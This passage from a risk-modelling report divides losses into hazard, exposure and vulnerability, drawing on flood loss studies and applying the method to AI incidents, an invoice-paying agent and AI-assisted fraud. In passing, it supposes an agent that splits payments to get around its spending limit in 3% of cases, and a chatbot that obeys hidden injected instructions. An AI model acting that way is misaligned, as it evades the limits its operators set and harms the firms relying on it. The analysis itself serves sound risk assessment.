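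The usual correction is to normalise past losses by scaling them up for growth in population and wealth. If a flood cost a town €10 million and the town now has four times as much property, the loss is recorded as €40 million. When normalised losses show no trend, some researchers conclude that the weather hasn't become more destructive. Critics object that normalising adjusts for growth in exposure but not for changes in vulnerability. If stronger floods alone would have raised losses by half, but better warnings and buildings cut the higher total by a third, normalised losses would stay flat while the hazard got worse.

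The result also depends on what researchers count. Paprotny, Sebastian and colleagues (2018), in *Trends in flood losses in Europe over the past 150 years*, corrected records going back to 1870 for changes in exposure and found that the area flooded each year and the number of people affected had increased, while deaths had fallen substantially. Someone who looked only at deaths might have concluded that floods had become milder.

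A later study estimates the components separately. Paprotny, Tilloy and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe*, reconstructed 1,729 damaging floods in 37 countries between 1950 and 2020. Their models turn weather data into river flows and sea levels, then into maps of flooded land, and finally into deaths, people affected and economic losses. They then ran each flood again with one driver set back to its 1950 state and all the others at their actual levels. For economic losses, the results were:

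| Driver | Component | Effect on economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term change in climate | Hazard | +8% |
| Reservoirs, land use and water demand upstream | Hazard | +4% |
| Growth of the regional economy | Exposure | +270% |
| Local land use and economic structure | Exposure | +6% |
| Flood defences | Hazard | between −14% and −21% |
| Share of value lost when a flood happens | Vulnerability | −63% |

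(The range for defences covers all three kinds of impact. The study lists defences separately, but they belong under hazard, like the levee in the section on autonomy.)

Flood losses nearly doubled, from €37 billion in the 1950s to €71 billion in the last decade of the study, but they fell by about two thirds relative to the size of the economy. This relative fall came mostly from lower vulnerability, while the change in climate made losses slightly worse. A reader who saw only the normalised series could easily conclude that floods had become less severe.

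The 8% compares actual losses with what they would have been in the climate of 1950, so it would also be a mistake to say that climate caused 8% of the rise in losses. It corresponds to about €7 of every €100 lost. This is a changed-last calculation, so the amount depends on today's wealth and vulnerability. The same 8% would have come to about €2 if regional economies had stayed at their 1950 size, and about €5 if vulnerability had also stayed at its 1950 level. *Flood generation processes shape socio-economic impacts by modulating adaptation efficiency* does a changed-first calculation, which holds exposure, defences and vulnerability at their 1950 levels and changes only the climate and the river catchments.

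Changed-last results can also add up to more than the total harm. *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change* combines the costs of disasters with estimates of how much emissions raised the risk of each one. It attributes 55,400 of the more than 70,000 deaths in the 2003 European heatwave to climate change. France later set up a heat warning system that can close schools and open cool rooms. If such a system could have saved 30,000 of the victims in 2003, its absence would account for 30,000 deaths. Both figures could be correct, even though they add up to more than the number of people who died.

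The flood estimates also have weaknesses. The study includes only floods that happened, so it leaves out the benefit of defences that prevented a flood entirely. Its estimate of the climate effect includes natural variation as well as the effect of emissions. Climate raised losses in much of the north-west and lowered them in several southern countries, which the European average does not show. A single event can also dominate a result. Changes to river catchments appear to have raised deaths from flash floods by 37%, largely because of one flood in 1962. When that flood is modelled with the catchment as it was in 1950, the river stays below the threshold for a damaging flood, so the estimate is zero deaths instead of 815.

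The vulnerability figure is probably the least certain. *Evolution of flood protection levels and flood vulnerability in Europe since 1950* describes the kind of statistical model behind it, which predicts relative losses from the flood's features, exposure, economic development and the quality of government. Relative loss is loss divided by exposure, so errors in the estimated water depth or property values can be mistaken for changes in vulnerability. Paprotny and colleagues mention an earlier study of river floods from 1980 to 2010 that found a much smaller reduction in vulnerability.

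They also leave out long-term links between the components. Better defences can make people feel safe enough to build on a flood plain, which researchers call the levee effect. The study would credit the defences with lower losses and count the new houses as growth in exposure, even if people built them because of the defences.

### AI incidents and growth in use

Recorded AI incidents have increased, but so has the use of AI. Trout and colleagues tried to separate the two by dividing an index of incidents by an index of usage, as road safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven. The incident index averages four series: entries in a public incident database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. The usage index combines the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business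 spending on AI models, which gets double weight.

Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19 times, so the ratio of the incident index to the usage index fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose only in the version whose incident index contained just the two companies' disclosures. Trout and colleagues attribute that rise partly to missing data for 2023.

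It is fairly clear that recorded incidents grew more slowly than use, but the size of the gap is much less certain. Entries in the public database roughly doubled while business spending grew 25-fold, so the ratio of entries to spending fell by 91%. But business spending is a poor denominator for incidents that mostly involve consumers. The only comparison that takes both numbers from one company divides OpenAI's moderation actions and reports by ChatGPT messages. From 2024 to 2025, the actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and the messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. This comparison is also imperfect, because the moderation figures include notices under a European law while the message count is worldwide.

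Judging whether AI has become safer per use requires knowing how reporting has changed. The public database relies on press coverage and volunteers. As AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering ordinary failures, and Trout and colleagues suspect that this outweighs the effect of growing public interest. If one incident in ten reached the database in 2023 and one in 115 did in 2025, the change in reporting would account for the entire 91% fall. It seems unlikely that reporting dropped that much, but a smaller drop could explain much of the fall.

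Company disclosures probably err in the other direction, because a company that looks harder finds more violations. If OpenAI caught half of all violations in 2024 and 60% in 2025, actual violations grew about 4.3 times instead of 5.1, and violations per message fell by 27% instead of 12%. Policy changes also affect the counts. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a feature that had made shared links discoverable, and removing those links made up over 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues excluded these removals, because including them would have made the 2024 figure for those actions more than five times as large and the trend to 2025 look far better.

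The absolute number of recorded incidents still rose, and that number matters more than the ratio to an insurer paying claims. Trout, the report's corresponding author, works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit if AI looked insurable, but the report openly states that the ratio doesn't show the absolute level of risk or how losses are distributed.

Dividing incidents by use, like normalising flood losses, corrects for some of the growth in exposure but doesn't separate hazard from vulnerability. Incidents per message could fall because models make fewer mistakes, because users catch more of them, or because people use AI for less important tasks.

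Incidents per customer can even fall while losses per customer rise. Suppose the invoice vendor's customers doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 over the two years, while faulty updates stayed at 0.2 a year. Incidents per customer halved, but the average annual loss rose from $1.4 million to $5.4 million, or from $1,400 to $2,700 per customer. An incident count doesn't show this rise because the $7 million event and the $27 million event each count as one incident.

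### SaferAI's shares by factor

The cyber report by Murray and colleagues contains one of the few published attempts to divide an increase in AI-related losses among its components. They estimate how much of the change due to AI comes from each of the four factors in their models (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage). To do this, they apply the Shapley method to the logarithm of the expected loss. Because the expected loss is the product of the four factors, the order in which the factors are changed makes no difference, and each factor's contribution is the change in its logarithm.

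None of the four factors dominates across the nine scenarios. The same factor can add a lot to the loss in one scenario, add little in another, and reduce it in a third. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. According to the simulated experts, criminals who attack more often run a greater risk of arrest and need more infrastructure.

The shares need careful reading when some factors fall. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts by 1.2, the chance of success by 1.5 and the damage per success by 0.8. Murray and colleagues' method divides each factor's logarithm by the sum of all four, ignoring minus signs in the sum, which gives shares of 33%, 15%, 33% and −18%. The number of attackers accounts for 33% of all the movement, up and down, but 53% of the net increase.

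The shares also don't show how much the loss changed. If each of the four factors rose by 1%, the loss would rise by about 4%. If each factor doubled, the loss would be 16 times as large. Each factor's share would be 25% in both cases.

Some of the negative shares may come from the simulated experts' narrower ranges, which also lowered some of the total losses. For quantities such as damage, the models calculate the average as

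$$\text{average} = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

If the most likely damage is $100,000 and the range runs from $50,000 to $1 million, the average is about $242,000. A simulated expert who keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to between $50,000 and $150,000 lowers the average to $100,000. Damage would then get a large negative share, although the expert never said that AI would reduce it. All four factors fell in the espionage scenario with the AI of late 2025, and Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the same effect.

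Simulated experts may also have inflated the share attributed to the chance of success. In the one scenario that human experts also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Suppose AI raises the chance of success by a factor of 1.5 and the number of attackers by a factor of 3, with no other changes. The chance of success should then get a 27% share. If the simulated experts estimate that the number of attackers rises by a factor of only 1.5, that share becomes 50%.

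*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's account of the project, says that the team has not yet tested the models against real incidents. The models also assume that defences stay the same as AI improves. A reader commented that asking experts directly for the total damage would probably give a better estimate, because they could allow for effects such as victims improving their defences. The team agreed that such effects matter and was unsure which approach gives better totals, but pointed out that a total alone would not show where the risk comes from. That is a good reason to divide the loss into factors, though the share attributed to each factor is only as reliable as the model that produces it.

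The same account uses the human experts' estimates for ransomware to divide the increase in the chance of success among the steps of an attack. With the AI of late 2025, most of the increase came from privilege escalation, in which an attacker already inside a system gains wider access to it. Lateral movement, or spreading to other machines, contributed little. With an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks, the increase was spread more evenly across the steps.

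In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues find that, across all nine scenarios, AI helps most with execution (running the malicious program), initial access and impact. The design of the models partly determines this result. To save time, they didn't ask for new estimates of steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success, so they couldn't attribute any of AI's effect to those steps. The shares of the effect attributed to steps such as execution may also include AI's help with evasion, because some scenarios fix evasion's chance of success at 100%. A company that took the shares literally might spend its money on stopping malicious programs from running, even if AI had mainly made them harder to detect.

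## Conventions for keeping the components distinct

Double counting and misattribution often begin when an analyst uses a number without knowing what it already includes. Agreed definitions and some record-keeping would prevent many of these errors. The seven conventions proposed below borrow from existing practices, but no standards body has adopted them as a set.

1. Name the harmed party and the point where the hazard meets it.
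2. Measure intensity at that point, without using the damage.
3. Give each variable one role, and record it in a register with its unit, its data source and the party that controls it.
4. Split breadth of deployment and autonomy into their parts before assigning them.
5. State a disposition as a rate per opportunity, with the conditions.
6. Write any dependence between components as an explicit term.
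7. Publish the attribution method along with the results.

All seven conventions require time or data, so they suit estimates that will be used to set a price or choose a remedy. A team that only wants a list of concerns can do without them.

### Crediting a flood defence once

Flood modellers have long had to decide which component a protective measure changes. A levee could count as reducing the hazard because it keeps water out of a street, the exposure because it shrinks the area that floods can reach, or the vulnerability because it reduces the damage that a given river level does to the town. *Vocabulary of Flood Risk Management Terms* (Shabman, Scodari and colleagues, 2014), a glossary for the US Army Corps of Engineers, lists levee systems among the ways to reduce the hazard. Stevens's thesis on British floods defines exposure both with and without defences, so there a levee can change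 the exposure instead.

Either choice can work, but a modeller who makes both will count the levee's effect twice. JBA Risk Management's *New UK Flood Model reveals one in four UK properties at risk* puts the yearly cost of flooding to British homes at £527 million with flood defences and £1.9 billion without them. (JBA sells flood models to insurers.) The defences remove about 72% of the cost. An insurer that started from the £527 million and deducted that share again would expect yearly losses of only about £146 million.

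Publishing both versions helps to prevent this, because users can see which one they have. The Environment Agency's *Flood Map for Planning* (2025) gave England one set of flood extents that ignores defences and another that assumes they work as designed. JBA keeps defended areas in a separate dataset from its flood maps, so clients can include all, some or none of them. In RMS's *The Value of Defense*, removing the defences from a British flood model raised the average annual loss from £0.7 billion to £1.8 billion, so the defences reduced the modelled loss by £1.1 billion a year.

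The two versions have to come from the same model. The Environment Agency warns in *How to use rivers and sea data* that the defended flood extent is larger than the undefended one in some places. It attributes this to poor data in some areas and its mixture of local and national models. Anyone who subtracted one map from the other in those places would conclude that the defences had made the flooding worse. The agency's planning service kept both maps only briefly. According to Cook (2025), in *Policy Update 27 August 2025*, an update that August replaced them with a single layer showing how flood zones could grow as the climate changes.

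Even with two maps, modellers need a rule for what counts as a defence. Shabman and colleagues put levee systems under hazard but ring levees under vulnerability, together with flood-proofing and raised buildings. Both can be banks of earth, but a levee system keeps water away from part of the floodplain, while a ring levee protects a particular property once the water has got there.

The equivalent boundary for AI is the point where the hazard reaches the harmed party. A developer's safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, act before that point, so they belong on the source side, like the levee system. The harmed party's protections, such as payment checks and backups, act after it, so they belong under vulnerability, like the ring levee.

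When a model includes both flood defences and protection fitted to individual properties, the modeller has to apply the defences first and the property protection to the losses that remain. JBA estimated for Flood Re, a British reinsurance scheme for homes, that property protection could cut yearly flood losses by about 50% if every suitable home had it. Taking 50% off the £1.9 billion yearly loss without defences would give a saving of £950 million, which is more than the £527 million of losses that remain with the existing defences.

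JBA Risk Management's *Modelling flood defence failure* explains that, because defences can fail, the company's model can also run a third way, in which some defences break during a flood. Developers could publish the same three figures for an AI safeguard. In the forged-invoice example from the section on dispositions, the model produces 50 forgeries a year, an external filter blocks 80% of them, and each forgery that gets through costs a firm $15,000.

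| Version | Forgeries that get through | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Filter switched off | 50 | $750,000 |
| Filter works as designed | 10 | $150,000 |
| One forgery in ten evades the filter entirely | 14 | $210,000 |

For British floods, the third figure barely differs from the second. In summer 2007, floodwater tested about 1,000 km of defences and broke through in four places. JBA had also lowered the official failure probabilities, which it thought too high, so the small difference partly reflects its own judgement. The third figure is likely to matter more for AI than for floods, because people who want forged invoices will deliberately look for a way around the filter.

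### The meeting point and the measure of intensity

An estimate that follows the first two conventions would open with a short statement, such as this one for the invoice agent: "The harmed parties are the firms that use the agent. The hazard reaches them when the agent orders a payment, and its intensity is the share of the money in those orders that is directed to wrong accounts."

Modelers have to name the harmed party first. In the manipulated chatbot example, the chatbot's 10% chance of obeying a hidden instruction plays a different role in the model depending on whether the harmed party is the shop or its customers. This convention follows FAIR's rule of naming a primary stakeholder.

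The main drawback is that each harmed party needs its own estimate, and adding the estimates together may count the same loss twice. Suppose a faulty update costs the invoice firms $7 million and the vendor pays them $2 million in compensation. The firms are then $5 million worse off and the vendor $2 million. The total loss is still $7 million, because the compensation only moved money from the vendor to the firms. An analyst who added the firms' original $7 million to the vendor's $2 million would wrongly report $9 million.

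Florida's regulators set a precedent for fixing the place and unit of measurement by specifying one-minute winds at a height of ten metres. British flood modelling shows what can happen when modellers get the intensity wrong and then correct the loss instead. Bates, Savage and colleagues (2023) recount in *A climate-conditioned catastrophe risk model for UK flooding* that England's official assessment in 2008 implied yearly flood damage of more than £5 billion, which was implausibly high because the predicted water was too deep. Later fixes included capping some losses, adjusting others by hand, and switching to a loss calculation that didn't use water depth. The figure had fallen to £0.66 billion by 2018, but without depth, nobody could use the calculation to estimate what a flood half a metre deeper would cost.

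Bates and colleagues kept hazard, exposure and vulnerability separate in their flood model. They included flood defences in the water simulation, took exposure from a database of buildings, and used standard curves to convert depth into damage. Their expected loss for 2020 was £730 million, close to the £714 million they derived from insurers' records. They also checked the simulated water levels against marks left by a 2005 flood in Carlisle and found a typical error of 0.41 m.

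Measuring the intensity of an AI hazard will often take a lot of work, and sometimes nobody will have done it. An analyst who has to infer intensity from the loss can divide the loss by exposure and vulnerability, as described under double counting, and should mark the result as inferred.

### One role for each variable

The register is a table with one row per variable. Each row records the variable's value and unit, its role, its source and who could change it. Most of the benefit comes from the role column, because an analyst who has already entered the number of customers under exposure is less likely to raise the hazard intensity later to account for "wide reach".

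Other fields keep similar records. Assa proposes a minimal reporting template for insurance that pays out according to a measured index, so that underwriters and supervisors can compare contracts. FEMA's *Levees in Risk Rating 2.0* documents the levee data used in American flood insurance separately from the loss calculation, and ranks the sources for each item. For AI, Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to record their evidence and assumptions, because an assessment may become invalid when an assumption about the system or its safeguards fails. Keeping the assumptions in a register makes it possible to notice when one has failed.

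Without such records, Bates and colleagues needed "considerable detective work" to find out which methods and data lay behind Britain's official flood figures. On the official maps, they couldn't tell areas without flood risk from areas that nobody had modelled. A register should therefore distinguish a zero from a blank. For an agent with access to a firm's ledger, for example, it should show whether someone looked for leaks and found none, or nobody has looked.

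A term that covers several variables cannot be given a single role, so each of the four meanings of "widely deployed" and the three meanings of "more autonomous" needs its own row. Murray and colleagues set a precedent by counting attackers and attempts separately. However, each part needs its own data, and there may only be a rough number for the whole. In that case, an analyst can keep the rough number as one row, provided that none of its parts appear elsewhere.

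An entry for a disposition should state how often the behavior occurs per opportunity and under what conditions. Aviation uses a rate of this kind. Murray and colleagues mention that American regulators require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. An entry for the invoice agent might read, "splits the payment to get around its limit in 3% of overdue invoices above that limit, version 4, filter on, test environment." This is more awkward than "misalignment: low" and goes out of date with version 5, but the firm can multiply the rate by its own count of such invoices.

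### Dependence and attribution

The sixth convention applies where the loss formula's assumption fails and vulnerability depends on which event caused the damage.

Suppose the 200 invoice firms with a human check replace it with an automated one from the agent's vendor. It works equally well, except that one faulty update in ten also disables it. The loss is then $7 million in most events and $9 million in the rest. With $q$ as the chance that a faulty update disables the check, the average loss per event is

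$$(1-q) \times \$7\text{m} + q \times \$9\text{m} = \$7.2\text{m} \quad \text{when } q = 0.1$$

A modeller could get the same average by raising the unrecovered share at these firms from 25% to 30%, but that would hide the $9 million event, which should happen about once in 50 years. An insurer with $8 million in reserve would want to know about that event. Giving $q$ its own row also gives someone a reason to ask the vendor how much code the agent and the check share.

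Climate research has a similar practice. According to Assa, assessing climate risk across a portfolio requires separating changes in hazard from changes in exposure, because their interaction can magnify or reduce losses. This is harder for AI because numbers like $q$ are often guesses. Leaving the row out is also a guess, because it sets $q$ to zero.

The seventh convention takes little work by comparison. In the section on misattribution, the hazard's share of a $20 million increase ranged from $3.5 million to $9 million, depending on the order of the changes. A vendor defending itself would prefer the lower figure, and its customers would prefer the higher one. Publishing the method lets a reader redo the division, and choosing it before the results are in makes it harder to pick one that gives a convenient answer.

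### A register for the invoice agent

For the running case, the register could look like this:

| Variable | Value and unit | Role | Data source | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty updates | 0.2 a year | Event frequency | Release log | Vendor |
| Customers that one update reaches | 60% of firms | Footprint | Rollout log | Vendor |
| Money ordered to wrong accounts | 2% of money routed | Intensity | Sample of payment orders | Vendor |
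| Firms using the agent | 1,000 firms | Exposure | Customer list | Firms and vendor |
| Money routed before the agent stops | $1m per firm | Exposure | Firms' ledgers | Firms and vendor |
| Firms with a human check | One in three | Vulnerability | Tests with planted errors | Firms |
| Misdirected money not recovered | 75% without a check, 25% with one | Vulnerability | Bank records | Firms and banks |

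Multiplying down the table gives the familiar $1.4 million a year:

$$0.2 \times (1{,}000 \times 60\%) \times \$1\text{m} \times 2\% \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3} \times 75\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 25\%\right) = \$1.4\text{m}$$

Two parties control the $1 million, which suggests that the row combines two variables. If each firm routes $100,000 a day and the vendor takes ten days to withdraw a faulty update, the firm decides the daily amount and the vendor mostly determines the delay. Halving the delay would halve the loss per event to $3.5 million, even if no firm changed what it does. Splitting the row would keep both numbers under exposure and show which party mainly controls each.

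### Fraudulent messages

The second example involves deliberate misuse. In one year, 2,000 offenders each use an AI model to send 5,000 fraudulent messages. The 10 million recipients get one message apiece, and 0.1% of them lose $500 each. The recipients are the harmed parties, and they are exposed to the hazard when a message arrives in their inbox.

| Variable | Value and unit | Role | Data source | Who controls it |
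|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders using the model | 2,000 a year | Event frequency | Account records, police reports | Offenders, and the developer through bans |
| Messages per offender | 5,000 a year | Event frequency | Developer's logs | Offenders, and the developer through usage limits |
| How convincing the messages are | Share of a fixed test panel who would pay | Intensity | Yearly panel test, not yet run | Developer and offenders |
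| Money each message asks for | $500 per recipient | Exposure | Victims' reports | Offenders |
| People on the offenders' lists | 10 million people | Exposure | Email providers | Companies that hold the addresses |
| Recipients who pay and never get the money back | 0.1% at this year's intensity | Vulnerability | Bank records | Recipients and banks |

The 10 million messages put $5 billion at stake, and 0.1% of that is $5 million. The offenders' output already fixes how many messages arrive, so the number of people on the lists isn't a separate factor in the multiplication. That number determines how many messages each person gets.

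The number of people who use the model therefore affects a different component in each example. When the invoice vendor doubles its customers, the exposure doubles because the new firms' money is also at risk. When the number of offenders doubles, they send 20 million messages. If they use the same lists, the same 10 million people get two messages each, so the number of attempts doubles but the group of people who could lose money does not change.

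An analyst who copied the invoice model might double both the messages and the recipients and get $20 million. The correct answer is $10 million if the second message works as well as the first. It probably won't, since some people will recognise the trick. If only 0.05% of recipients fall for the second message, the total is $7.5 million. In the invoice example, adding another firm gives the existing firms no such reason to lose less.

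Intensity is the weakest row because "how convincing" has no natural unit. The share of recipients who pay can't be used as the unit, since it measures the damage. Showing each year's messages to a similar panel of test readers would at least keep the readers constant. If the panel became twice as likely to pay, the modeller would expect the 0.1% to rise too, but would need real data to estimate by how much.

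### Event chains

The fraud case is simple enough to make the three components look unnecessary. Event-chain models, such as the one Murray and colleagues use for cyber crime, do without them and multiply only frequency, probability of success and harm. The messages need just one line:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.1\% \times \$500 = \$5\text{m}$$

An event-chain model also splits the 0.1% into steps. Suppose 20% of recipients open the message, 2% of those try to pay, and 25% of the payments go through and are never recovered. Multiplying these gives 0.1%, the single number for vulnerability that covers all three steps. A better AI model might raise the 2%, while a bank that held suspicious payments for a day would lower the 25%.

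Event chains are better for working out how much an AI model helps with a particular kind of misuse, and at which step. They also make it easy to compare losses with and without AI. If the offenders could have sent 4 million equally convincing messages without AI, the model added $3 million of the $5 million loss.

For the invoice agent, an event chain is less informative than separate components. It gives a frequency of 0.2 and a harm of $7 million, a figure that combines the number of firms, the money each one routes, the error rate and the checks. When the customers change, the modeller has to estimate the harm again. Separate components are better for an insurer with many different clients exposed to one event, or for anyone who wants to reuse last year's hazard estimate with this year's customers.

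Chains also depend on choosing the right scenarios. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method in their example taxonomy and model only a selection. They avoid steps whose outcomes would lead to different attack paths, which keeps the multiplication simple but leaves out attackers who change their plans. They also don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption to the labour market. The three components are also of little use for such harms, because it is hard to say when one event ends and the next begins.

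The two methods can be combined. A chain can describe how a request gets past refusal and a filter and becomes a message in someone's inbox, which gives the frequency of that event. Exposure and vulnerability can then describe what happens after the message arrives.

### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, raises a more fundamental objection. She argues that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended, because the parts interact in ways that nobody controlled. In her method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst first maps who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller gets. The analyst then asks when each control action would be dangerous, for example if it is missing when needed, comes too late or stops too soon.

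Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar case for AI. They criticise older methods that trace a failure along a chain to one root cause, because such methods miss feedback loops and indirect causes. A company's attitude to safety and the pressure to ship products quickly can affect many failures without being a step in any of those chains. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its people.

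The invoice agent could have an accident of this kind. The agent works well for a year, so approvers find few errors and start to click through faster. Their managers see the low error count and give them other work. The vendor gets few complaints and starts testing its updates for less time before releasing them. Each decision looks reasonable to the person making it. Then a faulty update arrives, and neither the vendor's tests nor the approvers catch it.

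After the accident, a modeller could enter everything in the register. The shorter tests raised the frequency of faulty updates, and the tired approvers raised vulnerability. But both changes came from the same long run of good results, and the register would have contained that link only if somebody had thought of it beforehand. The sixth convention only helps with dependence the modeller already suspects. An analyst can use STPA to look for other dependence by asking what the vendor would learn if approvers stopped checking. Here the vendor would learn nothing, because it couldn't distinguish a drop in reported errors from a drop in actual errors.

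A related problem, raised by Wisakanto and colleagues, is that engineers can't easily break a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power grid. This is a bigger problem for methods that calculate a system's failure rate from its parts than for methods that separate hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Those three components divide the loss, so a modeller can measure how often the agent misdirects money without knowing which part of the neural network caused it.

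STPA is the better choice for designing a deployment, deciding who should be able to stop an agent, and finding accidents that haven't happened yet. It doesn't produce a probability or a loss, so a firm can't use it to judge whether an extra approver is worth the salary, nor an insurer to set a premium. Touzet and colleagues adapt it to AI, along with other methods, for building scenarios, which they treat as separate from estimating likelihood and harm. A team with time for both could run STPA first and give each link it finds a row in the register. Some rows, such as the one for the effect of a hurried safety culture, may have to stay blank.

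### Where two modellers could still disagree

Two modellers can follow all seven conventions and still divide a loss differently, for instance because they choose different meeting points. Suppose email providers start to block half of the fraudulent messages. One modeller sets the meeting point at the provider's server, so there are still 10 million messages and vulnerability falls to 0.05%. Another sets it at the inbox, so 5 million messages arrive and vulnerability stays at 0.1%. Both calculate a loss of $2.5 million, but the first attributes the saving to vulnerability and the second to the hazard. A third analyst can see from the registers how the two models differ and why combining the 5 million messages with the 0.05% would count the blocking twice.

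Modellers may also disagree about what would happen without a safeguard. Switching off a filter in a model shows how many forgeries it blocks, but some of the people it stops would use another AI model or write the forgery themselves. One modeller might therefore credit the filter in the earlier table with the full $600,000 and another with $200,000, depending on how many of the people it blocks they expect to give up. Modellers can also disagree about dispositions, even when they accept the same test result, because they differ on how closely the test resembles ordinary use.

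Sometimes the disagreement is only about the numbers. RMS estimated that Britain's flood defences prevent £1.1 billion a year in losses to homes, businesses, industry and farms. JBA's figures imply about £1.4 billion for homes alone. Both firms subtracted the loss with defences from the loss without them, so double crediting doesn't explain the gap. The gap could come from differences in the models' age or in their levee heights, flood depths or repair costs. Each firm could run the other's flood depths through its own damage curves to find out how much of the gap comes from depth.
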